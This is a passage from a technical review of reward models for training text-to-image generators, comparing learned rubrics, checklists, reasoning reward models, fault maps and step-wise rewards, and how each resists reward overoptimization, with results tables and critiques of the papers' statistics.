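Feng and colleagues let a language model choose the criteria and weight them equally, whereas *AutoRubric-T2I* learns both the rules and their weights from human choices. Its reward resembles VisionReward's weighted sum of yes-or-no answers, but the method starts without prewritten questions and uses only 256 choices from the data used to train either HPSv3 or PickScore. An existing reward model helps to pick pairs in which one image is clearly better, so the method also depends indirectly on that model's training data.

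For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash looks at both images and explains why the person might have preferred the winner. It then turns the explanation into general rules, such as "the image should include every requested object". A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, judges each image against each rule. The image's score on a rule is the probability the judge gives to the answer "yes". The judge is instructed to answer "yes" if a rule concerns something not requested in the prompt.

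The next step finds weights for the rules that predict the human choices. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the person chose the first image in pair $i$ and −1 if they chose the second, and let $\Delta s_{ij}$ be the first image's score on rule $j$ minus the second's. The weights $w_j$ minimize

$$\lambda\sum_j |w_j| \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{256} \log \sigma\Bigl(z_i \sum_j w_j\,\Delta s_{ij}\Bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

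The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which must be an error, since minimizing it would then favour wrong predictions. The second term is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with a weighted sum of rule scores as the image's score. The first term is a penalty proportional to the total absolute weight, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A rule keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty, so the regression is sparse, with most redundant rules at exactly zero. The procedure then drops rules with negative weights and keeps at most the top twenty.

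Suppose the list has a rule about lighting with a weight of 1.5 and one about requested objects with a weight of 0.5. Image A scores 0.9 for lighting and 0.4 for objects, and image B scores 0.6 and 0.9. A's weighted total is 1.55 and B's is 1.35, so the model gives A a 55% chance of being preferred. If the person chose B, the list has misranked the pair.

In each of ten rounds, Gemini receives 16 misranked pairs and the current list of rules, describes what the list overlooked, and proposes new rules. In the example, it might find that A has no sofa and propose a rule against missing furniture. If A scores 0.1 on the new rule and B scores 0.9, a weight of 0.5 brings A's total to 1.60 and B's to 1.80, so B now ranks higher. The regression then runs again on the enlarged list. Later rounds draw more of their pairs from cases where both images score high, to find rules that separate good images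 from slightly better ones. A pair that has come up more than four times is left out, because the vote may be noise.

The procedure keeps the list that best predicts a separate set of choices. With HPSv3's data and the 8-billion-parameter judge, that list came from round 3, so the later rounds brought no measurable improvement.

### What the learned rules reward

The weights can be inspected, and they show that the list reflects much of the voters' taste. In the list learned from HPSv3's data, the heaviest rule, at 1.52, rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. The next two cover structural coherence (1.32) and sharp, rich detail (1.05). The three rules about including the requested objects have weights of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, which together make up about 6% of the total.

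One rule, with a weight of 0.76, ranks composition and atmosphere above correct text and object counts when an image looks much better. A generator could apparently earn reward under this list by adding dramatic light to everything, much as it does under HPSv2. But a developer can see the rule and delete it.

Some rules also make poor yes-or-no questions. One is that a coherent image with thematic mistakes is preferable to a corrupted image without them. This rule compares two images, but the judge is given only one. Its probability of answering yes may then reflect a general judgment of quality, in which case the rule works as another preference score.

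The learned list correctly predicts 63.9% of votes on HPSv3's own test pairs, which come from the data that supplied the choices, while HPSv3 gets 74.0%. The list does better than HPSv3 on MMRB2, a separate set of 1,000 expert-labelled pairs, with 62.5% against 59.4%. The same judge without any rules, scoring one image at a time, gets 58.0% on MMRB2 if ties count as half, but it ties on 63% of the pairs. Some of the list's improvement over this judge may therefore come from using probabilities, which seldom tie, rather than from the rules.

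### Training on the learned rules

*AutoRubric-T2I* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO, using HPSv3, PickScore, and rules learned from each scorer's data as rewards. It also tested rules from AutoRule, an earlier method for text that extracts rules from explanations of preferences but weights them equally and doesn't refine them. Qwen3-VL-8B judged images against both sets of rules. HPSv3 is built on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, so the gap in scorer size is much smaller than the one between HPSv2 and o4-mini.

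The tests were UniGenBench++, an extension of UniGenBench, and TIIF, another benchmark of instruction-following. Each has short and long versions of its prompts.

| Training reward | UniGenBench++ short | Its style score | UniGenBench++ long | TIIF short | TIIF long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.0 | 87.6 | 64.0 | 65.3 | 62.7 |
| HPSv3 | 58.8 | 81.2 | 62.6 | 68.8 | 64.3 |
| AutoRule, HPSv3 data | 62.1 | 90.2 | 66.3 | 69.1 | 67.2 |
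| Learned rubric, HPSv3 data | 62.7 | 90.0 | 66.9 | 71.6 | 67.9 |
| PickScore | 61.0 | 84.8 | 64.4 | 68.3 | 66.1 |
| AutoRule, PickScore data | 62.0 | 88.2 | 65.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| Learned rubric, PickScore data | 62.4 | 90.4 | 67.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |

The learned rubric beat the single score in every overall comparison, by 1.4 to 4.3 points. The clearest sign that it resists overoptimization is the style score on short UniGenBench++ prompts, which fell by 6.4 points with HPSv3 as the reward and rose by 2.4 with the rubric learned from the same kind of data. These prompts ask for many styles, so a generator that drifts toward one look would lose points.

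AutoRule, which weights its rules equally, protected style just as well, with a score of 90.2. With HPSv3's data, it also achieved most of the learned rubric's gain over HPSv3 on three of the four tests. On short UniGenBench++ prompts, for example, AutoRule scored 3.3 points higher than HPSv3, and the learned rubric added only another 0.6. Learning and refinement mattered more with PickScore's data. Overall, asking a vision-language model explicit questions seems to have helped at least as much as finding the best questions.

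HPSv3's effect also varied by benchmark, lowering both UniGenBench++ scores but raising both TIIF scores. The grammar score on short UniGenBench++ prompts fell even with the rubric, from 62.3 to 58.6, though it fell further with HPSv3, to 53.2.

These benchmarks check prompt content with explicit questions, so they favor a rubric reward, as any checklist benchmark favors a checklist reward. This bias is less severe than for Feng and colleagues, because the learned rubric puts most of its weight on looks and its rules don't follow the benchmark's categories. Still, worse lighting, repeated faces or a loss of variety wouldn't lower the score on either benchmark.

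### What the training curves leave open

*AutoRubric-T2I* reports results from between 100 and 500 training steps, with a checkpoint every 25 steps. Its appendix plots each run's reward on training and evaluation prompts, and the rubric reward rises steadily on both. Both curves measure the training reward itself, so they can't show whether quality peaked and then fell.

The appendix also compares the spread of each reward's scores. The paper treats HPSv3's wide spread as a sign of noise and PickScore's very narrow spread as a sign that PickScore doesn't distinguish between good images, but it counts the rubric's low spread as an advantage. Each reward has its own scale, so the raw spread can't separate noise from useful differences. A better test would be how often each reward agrees with people about images from the same prompt.

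Pictures from several stages of training give more direct evidence that images get visibly worse under the single scores as the reward rises, and hold up better under the rubric. In one example, the prompt describes only a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. After 500 steps, the HPSv3-trained generator adds a person, while the rubric-trained one keeps to the hat and the snowball. A single score can evidently fail within 500 steps, but a checklist may take longer to fail, especially if its errors take longer to find.

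Feng and colleagues give even less information about the course of training. With the checklist reward, the Phi-3 generator scored 0.823 on GenEval after one pass through the data and 0.847 after three, so the score was still rising when training ended. GenEval overlaps so heavily with the reward that a fall in general quality might not have lowered the score. Neither paper measures how much images for the same prompt differ, so either generator could have lost diversity undetected.

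### Two human comparisons

Feng and colleagues showed users anonymous images from all the trained generators, in random order, and asked them to pick the best one for each of 100 prompts. Users chose the checklist-trained generator's image most often. But the annotation criteria, according to their caption, covered how well an image followed the rubric as well as the prompt, which would give that generator an advantage.

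*AutoRubric-T2I* had 30 graduate students choose among four images for each of 20 prompts. One image came from the base model, and the other three came from generators trained on the single score, AutoRule and the learned rubric. The learned rubric won 44.8% of the 600 votes, with a reported 95% interval of 40.7% to 48.9%. That interval treats all the votes as independent, although 30 people voted on the same four images for each prompt. With $m = 30$ votes per prompt, correlation between votes multiplies the variance by a design effect of $1 + 29\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two votes on the same prompt.

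| Correlation between votes | Design effect | Equivalent independent votes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 600 | 41% to 49% |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 154 | 37% to 53% |
| 0.3 | 9.7 | 62 | 32% to 57% |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 39 | 29% to 60% |

Even the widest of these intervals excludes 25%, the share that random choice would give. An interval would include 25% only if the correlation exceeded about 0.8, so the learned rubric very probably did better than the average of the four generators.

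A developer choosing a reward needs to know whether it beat the single score, but the paper gives only the winner's share of the vote, not how the other 55.2% was divided. If the single-score generator came second with 30%, the winner would lead by about 15 points. With a correlation of 0.3, the margin of error on that lead would be about 21 points, so the vote couldn't rule out a tie.

### Rubrics in later projects

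Later work in 2026 has used rubrics as rewards but has not repeated the comparison with a single score. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) comes closest to a replication. Like *AutoRubric-T2I*, it derives its criteria from human choices. A vision-language model explains each choice, a second check keeps only the criteria that lead to the same choice, and a language model merges them into one structured rubric.

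The rubric then becomes part of a judge's instructions. The generator draws two images for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. Unlike a checklist, this method has no natural stopping point. Even when both images meet every criterion, the judge must pick a winner, and that image earns as much as if it had won by a wide margin.

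A judge's choice also depends partly on which image it sees first. Without a rubric, swapping the images changed the judges' results by 30 to 35 points. A rubric built from human choices reduced this to 9 or 10. The generator can't exploit the remaining bias because it doesn't control the order, but the wrong verdicts still add noise.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, this training raised FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.80 on GenEval and from 83.8 to 85.8 on DPG-Bench. The main comparisons are with the base model and other generators, not with FLUX.1-dev trained on a preference score, so they don't show what the rubric contributed beyond the training itself. GenEval rose only to 0.74 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, which is consistent with Feng and colleagues' findings about the judge. The base scores differ widely between the two papers (Feng and colleagues give the same generator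 0.81 and 64.0), so only comparisons within each paper are safe.

Developers of large systems seem reluctant to rely on a checklist alone. *WeLM-Image* (2026), a report on an image generator from Tencent, uses a RubricRL-style checklist only for prompt content. Separate models reward aesthetics, correct lettering and natural appearance, and training normalizes each score before adding them together. Ban and colleagues also combine their checklist with a preference score, and they add detectors for known exploits.

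Tencent's team also changed how the checklist works. Its judge sees all the images for a prompt together, which makes small differences easier to notice, and must give evidence for every answer. The team tracks pass rates separately for each kind of criterion, so that progress on common requirements can't hide failures on rare ones. For image editing, it goes further and multiplies the other marks by the mark for following the instruction:

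$$r = r_P\,(0.4 + 0.4\,r_C + 0.2\,r_Q)$$

Here $r_P$ is the score for following the instruction, $r_C$ for leaving the rest of the image unchanged and $r_Q$ for visual quality, all between 0 and 1. A generator that returns the original image unchanged might score 0 on $r_P$ and 1 on the other two. This formula would then give a reward of 0, while a weighted average could still give a high one.

Before training text-to-image generation, the team also removes prompts on which nearly all of the base model's images succeed or nearly all fail. On these prompts, the checklist would give no signal and the aesthetic reward alone would determine the update. The team estimates success only once, from the base model before training, so the same problem can still arise on prompts that the model learns to satisfy later.

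## Reward models that reason first or mark where an image is wrong

A checklist's questions are fixed before the generator draws anything, whereas a reasoning reward model writes a new analysis of each image, so it can in principle catch faults the checklist left out. A dense reward identifies where in the image, or at which generation step, something went wrong. Both provide far more information than a preference score, but training often discards much of it before it reaches the generator.

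### From a written analysis to a number

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained UnifiedReward-Think to compare two images for the same prompt. The model scores each image out of ten for matching the prompt, for aesthetics and for authenticity, and explains each score in a sentence or two. It then adds up the scores and picks the image with the higher total. For a prompt about a boy eating ramen in a restaurant, one image scored 9, 8 and 9 and the other 8, 7 and 7, so the first won by 26 to 22.

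The optimizer needs a number for each image, and a developer can get one in several ways. One is to have a model compare images in pairs and use each image's win rate, as *Pref-GRPO* does. Another is to have a model analyze one image at a time and write a score at the end, but written scores are coarse, which is why UnifiedReward tied so often on Hong and colleagues' pairs. A third is to use the probability that the model gives to a particular word, as ArtifactReward does. If the model is asked "Is image 2 better than image 1?" and gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the reward is 0.7.

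Probabilities seldom tie, but they may become less useful after a written analysis. Once the model has written in favour of image 2, the probability of "yes" is likely to be close to 1 whether image 2 is slightly or much better. The reward then still separates good images from bad ones, but it can't rank the good ones.

### What an analysis can prevent

Reasoning first should tie a reward model's verdict to things in the image. If a generator has learned that saturated colours raise its score, they shouldn't help much with a model that has to write down whether the fox is asleep and how many legs it has. In one training example from *RewardDance*, a reward model from ByteDance, the written reason is that the dog in one image has black ears although the prompt asked for white ones, which more saturated colours wouldn't fix.

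But a model can write plausible reasoning and still take its answer from a shortcut, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that adding up the scores prevents this, because the verdict then follows from the reasoning. Adding them up doesn't ensure that the scores describe the image accurately, though. In its last training stage, UnifiedReward-Think was rewarded only for the correct format and the correct final verdict, so scores invented to fit that verdict received the same reward as accurate ones.

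The ramen comparison shows that seemingly separate scores can depend on one impression. The analysis counts the losing image's closer focus on the boy's face against it three times, for taking attention from the restaurant, distracting from the composition, and making the scene less typical of a restaurant meal. A generator trained on these scores could raise all three by changing how it frames faces.

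Some reasoning models learn from explanations written after the scores were assigned. ImageDoctor, which writes an analysis and marks faults on the image, was trained on explanations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *ImageDoctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini the scores that people had assigned, asked for reasoning that would lead to them, and told it to write as if it had seen only the image. ImageDoctor may have learned a good deal about images from these explanations, but they don't show how people arrived at the scores.

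A reward model can also inherit its teacher's errors. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward based on an AI judge inherits the judge's blind spots, which the trained model can exploit. UnifiedReward-Think learned its style of reasoning from GPT-4o, so GPT-4o would be a poor held-out judge for a generator trained with UnifiedReward-Think as its reward.

### How much the reasoning adds to accuracy

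Wang and colleagues compared versions of their model with and without reasoning. The table gives the percentage of human choices on GenAI-Bench that each version predicted correctly, leaving out pairs that people called a tie.

| Version | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, the starting model | 70.9 | 77.2 |
| Further training on verdicts, no reasoning | 71.3 | 78.4 |
| UnifiedReward-Think, answering directly | 71.9 | 81.6 |
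| UnifiedReward-Think, reasoning first | 72.5 | 82.3 |

On images, writing the analysis before answering added only 0.6 points. Learning to reason seems to help even when the model answers directly, but the total gain over the starting model is only 1.6 points. Accuracy rose much more, from 67.5% to 73.8%, on a benchmark of answers to questions about a picture. Reasoning may therefore help more with checking facts about an image than with choosing the better-looking of two images.

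Reasoning had a similarly small effect on ImageDoctor. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.741 with people's scores when it wrote an analysis, and 0.729 when a fixed template replaced the analysis. Guo and colleagues offer the version without reasoning for uses where speed matters, including reward training.

Speed matters because a training run needs many judgments. Judging every pair in a group of eight images takes 28 comparisons, each with its own analysis of both images, for every prompt at every step. Wang and colleagues list the longer running time as a limitation of their method.

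None of these accuracy figures measures resistance to overoptimization. Wang and colleagues didn't train an image generator, and nobody had optimized the test images against the scorer. A scorer that is right on 72.5% of ordinary pairs could do far worse on images that a generator has learned to produce because the scorer overrates them.

### A generator trained with and without reasoning data

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains generators with a reward model that receives the prompt, a reference image, a new image and a list of criteria. The reward is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better than the reference. The reward model also chooses the references, picking the best of several images drawn from the generator before this training. Training then backpropagates the probability to the generator.

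The reward model learned from reasons written by a larger model, Seed-VL 1.5. Some examples put the reasons before the verdict and others put them after it. To save time when training the generator, Wu and colleagues used the format with the verdict first and took the reward from the verdict. No analysis comes before the score at this stage, so RewardDance tests whether learning from reasons makes a better scorer, rather than using a reasoning reward model in the strict sense.

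Their results with Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's own generator, allow a comparison with simpler rewards. People checked whether images for 240 prompts contained each prompt's main elements, which gave a score out of 100.

| Reward | Alignment score |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 74.1 |
| Ordinary score for one image | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes" for one image | 81.0 |
| Probability of "yes" against a reference image | 81.6 |
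| The same, after learning from written reasons | 83.6 |

The middle three rows use a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The last row probably does too, since its baseline is also 81.6. An ordinary single score from a model of this size produced 6.6 of the 9.5 points gained, and learning from reasons added 2.0.

Even those 2.0 points may not come from reasoning. The explanations also passed on knowledge from a stronger model, so a fair control would train on that model's verdicts alone. Chance could also account for part of the gain. If each prompt were scored pass or fail, a score near 82 on 240 prompts would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. The true error should be smaller, because the evaluators checked several elements per prompt and both generators made images from the same prompts.

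Other choices mattered at least as much. Increasing the reward model from 8 to 26 billion parameters raised the score from 81.6 to 84.8. Using the two best of 16 images as references instead of the two worst raised it from 80.6 to 83.6. A developer who replaces a small preference scorer with a large reasoning model therefore can't assume the reasoning caused the improvement. The gain from the reasoning judge in *Pref-GRPO* may also have other causes.

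The human raters judged only how well images matched the prompt's content. Both generators that Wu and colleagues trained also improved on GenEval, FLUX.1-dev from 0.66 to 0.75 and Seedream from 0.69 to 0.79, but GenEval also checks how well images match the prompt's content. Neither evaluation would detect oversaturation or a single repeated style.

### Reward variance as evidence of resistance

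Wu and colleagues base their claim that large reward models resist hacking on the variance of the training reward within a window of 1,000 iterations. Late in training, the variance nearly disappeared with 1- and 2-billion-parameter reward models but stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter model. They take low variance as a sign that the generator has collapsed to uniform images with high rewards, and high variance as a sign that it still produces varied images.

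A collapse of this kind would indeed lower the variance, but so would several harmless changes. One comes from using a probability as the reward. A reward model computes the probability of "yes" from an internal score $z$ (the difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no") as

$$R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two images with internal scores of −0.5 and 0.5 get rewards of 0.38 and 0.62, a gap of 0.24. Internal scores of 3.5 and 4.5 are just as far apart, but they give rewards of 0.971 and 0.989, a gap of 0.018. As a generator improves and most of its images beat the reference, the variance of the reward shrinks even if the images differ as much as before. A stricter reward model that seldom goes above 0.7 would keep a high variance because its rewards would mostly stay below the range near 1 where the gaps shrink.

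High variance can also be misleading. A reward model that returned random numbers would show high variance throughout training. So might a generator that had learned to exploit the reward model on half its prompts, if it earned 0.9 on those and 0.4 on the rest. A reward that is still rising also varies more within a window than one that has levelled off.

Wu and colleagues also compare the variance of a regression score with that of a probability of "yes", both from 2-billion-parameter models, and interpret the probability's larger fluctuations as greater robustness. But the regression score has an arbitrary scale and the probability lies between 0 and 1, so their variances aren't directly comparable.

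A held-out reward is better evidence than the variance of the training reward, because the variance comes from the same scorer that the generator may be exploiting. If the training reward rises while an unrelated scorer's reward falls, at least one of them is wrong, and a person can look at the images to find out which. For images, the curves in *RewardDance* follow only the training reward, so they can't show when quality peaked or whether it fell.

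### Scores and fault maps from the same annotators

Fault maps for generated images draw on Rich Human Feedback, a project from 2023. According to Guo and colleagues, its dataset has about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic, labelled by 27 annotators. Each image has scores for plausibility, aesthetics, prompt alignment and overall quality, plus two heatmaps, one marking artifacts and the other marking parts that don't fit the prompt. The project included a model trained to predict all of these from the image and prompt.

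ImageDoctor was trained on the same dataset. It first lists rectangles that may contain faults, then writes its analysis and gives the four scores. A small additional network draws the two heatmaps. On images that contained artifacts, ImageDoctor's artifact maps correlated at 0.57 with the annotators' maps, but the corresponding correlation for prompt mismatches was only 0.23.

Guo and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree about where a mismatch is. Some mismatches have no location. If the prompt asks for a fox and the image shows an empty sofa, there are no fox pixels to mark. A fault map is therefore better suited to broken anatomy than to missing content.

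### A different advantage for each region

Ordinary Flow-GRPO gives every pixel of an image the same advantage. An excellent fox with a fifth leg beats its group, so the optimizer reinforces the leg along with everything else. Guo and colleagues' version, DenseFlow-GRPO, adds a reward $R_P$ for each location to the reward $R$ for the whole image. For image $i$ and the pixel in row $h$ and column $w$, the total is

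$$R_D^i(h,w) = R^i + R_P^i(h,w)$$

and the advantage compares this total with those of the other images at the same location:

$$A^i(h,w) = \frac{R_D^i(h,w) - \text{mean}\bigl(R_D^1(h,w),\dots,R_D^G(h,w)\bigr)}{\text{std}\bigl(R_D^1(h,w),\dots,R_D^G(h,w)\bigr)}$$

Suppose a group has two fox pictures, each divided into four regions. Image A has an overall reward of 0.8 and image B 0.6. B has no faults, while A has an extra leg in the lower right, where the heatmap's fault value is 0.6. Guo and colleagues don't explain how the heatmap becomes $R_P$, so this example subtracts the fault value.

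| Region | A's reward | B's reward | A's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| Upper right | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| Lower left | 0.8 | 0.6 | +1 | −1 |
| Lower right | 0.2 | 0.6 | −1 | +1 |

The optimizer now reinforces three quarters of image A and discourages the part with the extra leg. It can do this because a flow-matching generator with added noise assigns a probability to each location's next value as well as to the whole image, which lets the optimizer weight each location's share of the gradient by that location's advantage.

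The example also shows two weaknesses. The first is that dividing by the spread magnifies small differences, as it does for whole images. If the map had given the leg 0.21, its advantage would still be −1, and at 0.19 it would be +1. The second is that the comparison assumes the same location shows the same thing in every image. If B's fox lies at the other end of the sofa, the lower right of B contains only upholstery, and the optimizer reinforces that upholstery because A's fox has a bad leg.

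Giving each region its own advantage doesn't confine changes to that region either, because all regions share the generator's weights. An update that discourages a leg in one place can affect legs and other things elsewhere.

### ImageDoctor as a training reward

Guo and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on Pick-a-Pic prompts for 1,300 iterations with different rewards. They then scored images for DrawBench, a different prompt set, with three scorers that weren't used as rewards. RichHF is the model from the Rich Human Feedback project.

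| Reward | ImageReward | CLIP score | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.818 | 0.951 | 2.903 |
| PickScore | 1.002 | 0.941 | 2.940 |
| RichHF scores | 0.879 | 0.944 | 2.921 |
| ImageDoctor scores | 1.029 | 0.956 | 2.960 |
| ImageDoctor scores and map | 1.100 | 0.969 | 3.000 |

The last two rows can be compared unusually directly because the same model supplied the scores in both runs. Adding the map raised all three held-out scores, and on ImageReward it accounted for 0.071 of the 0.098-point gap between PickScore and the full method. RichHF also gives several scores but did worse than PickScore on two of the three measures, so splitting the score evidently wasn't enough without accurate component scores.

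Guo and colleagues summarize the result as a 10% improvement over scalar rewards. The figure seems to be the ratio of the two ImageReward scores, 1.100 to 1.002, and ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. On UnifiedReward, the same calculation gives 2%.

The table reports one finished run for each reward. The PickScore run scored slightly lower on CLIP, which hints at weaker prompt-following, but the table doesn't show quality peaking and then falling under either kind of reward. Guo and colleagues didn't measure overoptimization during training or ask people to rate the trained generators' images. They show pictures in which the map helped to remove local artifacts. But only two scorers in the table, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, have any record of detecting such artifacts, and both missed many in Hong and colleagues' test.

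A generator could also learn to exploit the map, for instance by hiding the fox's legs in shadow. The map comes from a network trained on regions that people marked, mostly in images from older generators.

### A fault map inside a single score

A map can help even if the generator never receives it. *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) studies super-resolution, the task of turning a small, degraded image into a large, detailed one. A common reward for this task is CLIP-IQA, which gives one quality score to the whole image. Liu and colleagues found that CLIP-IQA is barely sensitive to local distortions, and that generators trained on it produce images with artifacts and an unrealistic painted look.

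Their reward model extends CLIP-IQA with a second network that draws a fault map $M$, with values from 0 for clean to 1 for faulty. The model multiplies the image's features $f$ by the map, location by location, and a small network turns the result into a score:

$$S = \text{MLP}(f \odot M)$$

The generator receives only $S$. As printed, the formula removes the features of any region with a fault value of zero, so all images with a blank map would get the same score. This reward would stop driving changes to the generator once it detected no more faults, as a checklist does when an image passes every question.

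Training data for such a map is easy to produce for super-resolution. Liu and colleagues degraded good photographs, had existing models restore them, and pasted patches of the restored versions into the originals. This gave them 30,000 images with faults in known places. They computed the correct map for each image from its differences with the original, both in pixels and in the features of another vision network. A text-to-image generator has no original to compare with, so this method doesn't transfer directly, and people have to mark the faults by hand.

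The comparison with CLIP-IQA is close to a direct test of overoptimization. Liu and colleagues trained three super-resolution models on each reward and tested them on four datasets. In all 12 combinations, training on CLIP-IQA raised the CLIP-IQA score and lowered three held-out quality scores (MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE). Training on FinPercep-RM raised all three held-out scores. The table shows results for one model, DiT4SR, on one dataset.

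| Reward | CLIP-IQA | MUSIQ | MANIQA | LIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.578 | 71.8 | 0.632 | 4.36 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.583 | 70.5 | 0.615 | 4.23 |
| FinPercep-RM, no curriculum | not given | 72.0 | 0.645 | not given |
| FinPercep-RM, full method | 0.586 | 73.5 | 0.658 | 4.57 |

The third row matters because FinPercep-RM made training unstable. Small local penalties caused the updates to swing back and forth. The full method therefore trains the generator first on plain CLIP-IQA, then on a series of reward models that are increasingly good at detecting faults. Without this curriculum, the MUSIQ score hardly rose above the base model's. The fault-aware reward seems to have prevented the damage that CLIP-IQA caused, but most of the improvement depended on introducing the reward gradually.

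The result held with direct backpropagation, DPO and a group-relative method, so it doesn't depend on one optimizer. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the map from the effect of the training data. FinPercep-RM was trained on 30,000 examples of exactly the artifacts that super-resolution models produce, and CLIP-IQA wasn't. The right control would be a version of CLIP-IQA trained on the same examples to give a single score without a map.

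In 5 of the 12 combinations, training on FinPercep-RM raised the CLIP-IQA score more than training on CLIP-IQA itself did. This is odd for a case of reward hacking, because if the CLIP-IQA runs had optimized their reward hard, they should have raised that score more in all 12.

In the user study, people preferred DiT4SR trained on FinPercep-RM to the untrained DiT4SR 79% of the time for realism and 77% for fidelity. They didn't compare it with DiT4SR trained on CLIP-IQA, so the evidence that FinPercep-RM resisted exploitation better than CLIP-IQA comes from automatic scores of the finished models.

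### Feedback for each generation step

A dense reward can also assign separate rewards to different denoising steps. Flow-GRPO applies a single advantage to all steps, so a late step that spoiled the hands can share the credit for an early step's good composition. *DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate reward for each step. It is unrelated to DenseFlow-GRPO, which separates regions of the image but still scores only the finished picture.

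Rewarding a step requires a scorer that can judge a noisy, half-finished image, which most reward models can't do. In *DRM* (CVPR 2026), Zhang, Yang and colleagues built one from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that already processes noisy images at every stage. They removed its last three layers and added a small network that outputs a score. The resulting model learned from 1.4 million pairs of images, with noise added to both images in each pair, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

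On clean images from HPSv3's test set, the scorer, DRM, agreed with people's preferences 74% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 73% at one noise level and 65% at a higher one. DRM works at every step, but it still gives each image one overall number, so it is a scalar preference score.

During training, the generator samples six versions of the next step from one noisy image. DRM scores all six, and the optimizer compares them only with one another. Zhang and colleagues compared this step-wise training with ordinary training on DRM, PickScore and HPSv3, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium as the generator.

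| Training | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.01 | 16.76 | 8.95 |
| PickScore | 1.14 | 16.94 | 9.64 |
| HPSv3 | 1.15 | 16.90 | 9.71 |
| DRM, final image only | 1.14 | 16.95 | 10.07 |
| DRM, every step | 1.17 | 17.04 | 10.28 |

Scoring every step did better than scoring only the final image on all three measures. But these measures aren't independent held-out rewards, because DRM learned from HPSv3's dataset and parts of the Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward datasets, and so shares training data with every scorer in the table. All four rewards raised all three scores, so no run visibly failed by these measures, and the comparison can't show which reward resists failure better. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained generators and no measure of how varied their images were.

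The step-wise advantages may also be unreliable in the early steps, when the image is noisiest and DRM is least accurate. The six versions differ only by the noise of a single step, so their scores are likely to be close together. Zhang and colleagues divide by the spread of the six scores at every step, which makes a meaningless early difference count as much as a clear late one.

The best evidence that step-level rewards help with overoptimization is still the 2024 comparison in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, which found more varied images at equal aesthetic scores. Zhang and colleagues emphasize speed instead. Step-wise training raised DRM's score about 3.5 times as fast as ordinary training, measured in computing time. If DRM has an exploitable bias, the generator may learn to exploit it sooner, so a developer who switches to step-wise rewards should save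 and check images more often.

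## How checklist rewards are gamed, and what gates and vetoes do about it

A generator trained on a checklist alone can end up worse than one trained on a preference score alone. Ban and colleagues found this with FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters. Combining the two rewards worked much better than either alone, but the generator learned to exploit the combination too, so the team added gates and vetoes to block those exploits.

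### Preference, checklist and both

All the runs used DiffusionNFT for up to 150 steps. The preference score came either from the team's own model, trained on Arena votes, or from PickScore. Two vision-language judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, compared each trained generator's images with the base model's for 1,000 prompts, judging every pair in both orders. The table gives the trained generator's win rate, so 0.500 is an even match. The constraint is the second checklist, which covers things that should be absent.

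| Training reward | Preference scorer | Gemini | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scorers, in stages | PickScore and HPSv2 | 0.290 | 0.396 |
| Checklist only | none | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Preference only | Arena | 0.507 | 0.417 |
| Preference only | PickScore | 0.461 | 0.517 |
| Preference and checklist | Arena | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Preference and checklist | PickScore | 0.577 | 0.537 |
| The same, with constraint on every prompt | Arena | 0.605 | 0.556 |
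| The same, with constraint on every prompt | PickScore | 0.520 | 0.499 |
| The same, with gated constraint | Arena | 0.642 | 0.561 |
| The same, with gated constraint | PickScore | 0.581 | 0.611 |

Each figure has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points. The checklist-only generator did 5 to 15 points worse than the preference-only ones. Its best Gemini result at any checkpoint was 0.366, so it was already far behind the base model at the first checkpoint, step 30, and never recovered.

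The first row shows the recipe released with DiffusionNFT. It uses PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIP's text-matching score as rewards throughout, and adds an object-detection reward in one stage and a lettering reward in another. It has more separate scorers than any other reward in the table, yet it did worst under Gemini and second worst under GPT-5.4.

The judges disagree about training on preference alone. Gemini rated the generator trained with the Arena model about equal to the base model, while GPT-5.4 rated it clearly worse. For the generator trained with PickScore, Gemini gave the lower rating. On prompt-following, which Gemini judged separately, both generators fell below 50% and kept falling as training continued, even though the one trained with the Arena model stayed competitive on looks.

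Adding the checklist to the preference score raised the win rate in all four comparisons, by 2 to 14 points. On 791 prompts from another benchmark, the gain was smaller, from 0.527 to 0.556, while the checklist-only generator scored 0.336. Ban and colleagues suggest that that benchmark's simpler prompts left less for a checklist to improve.

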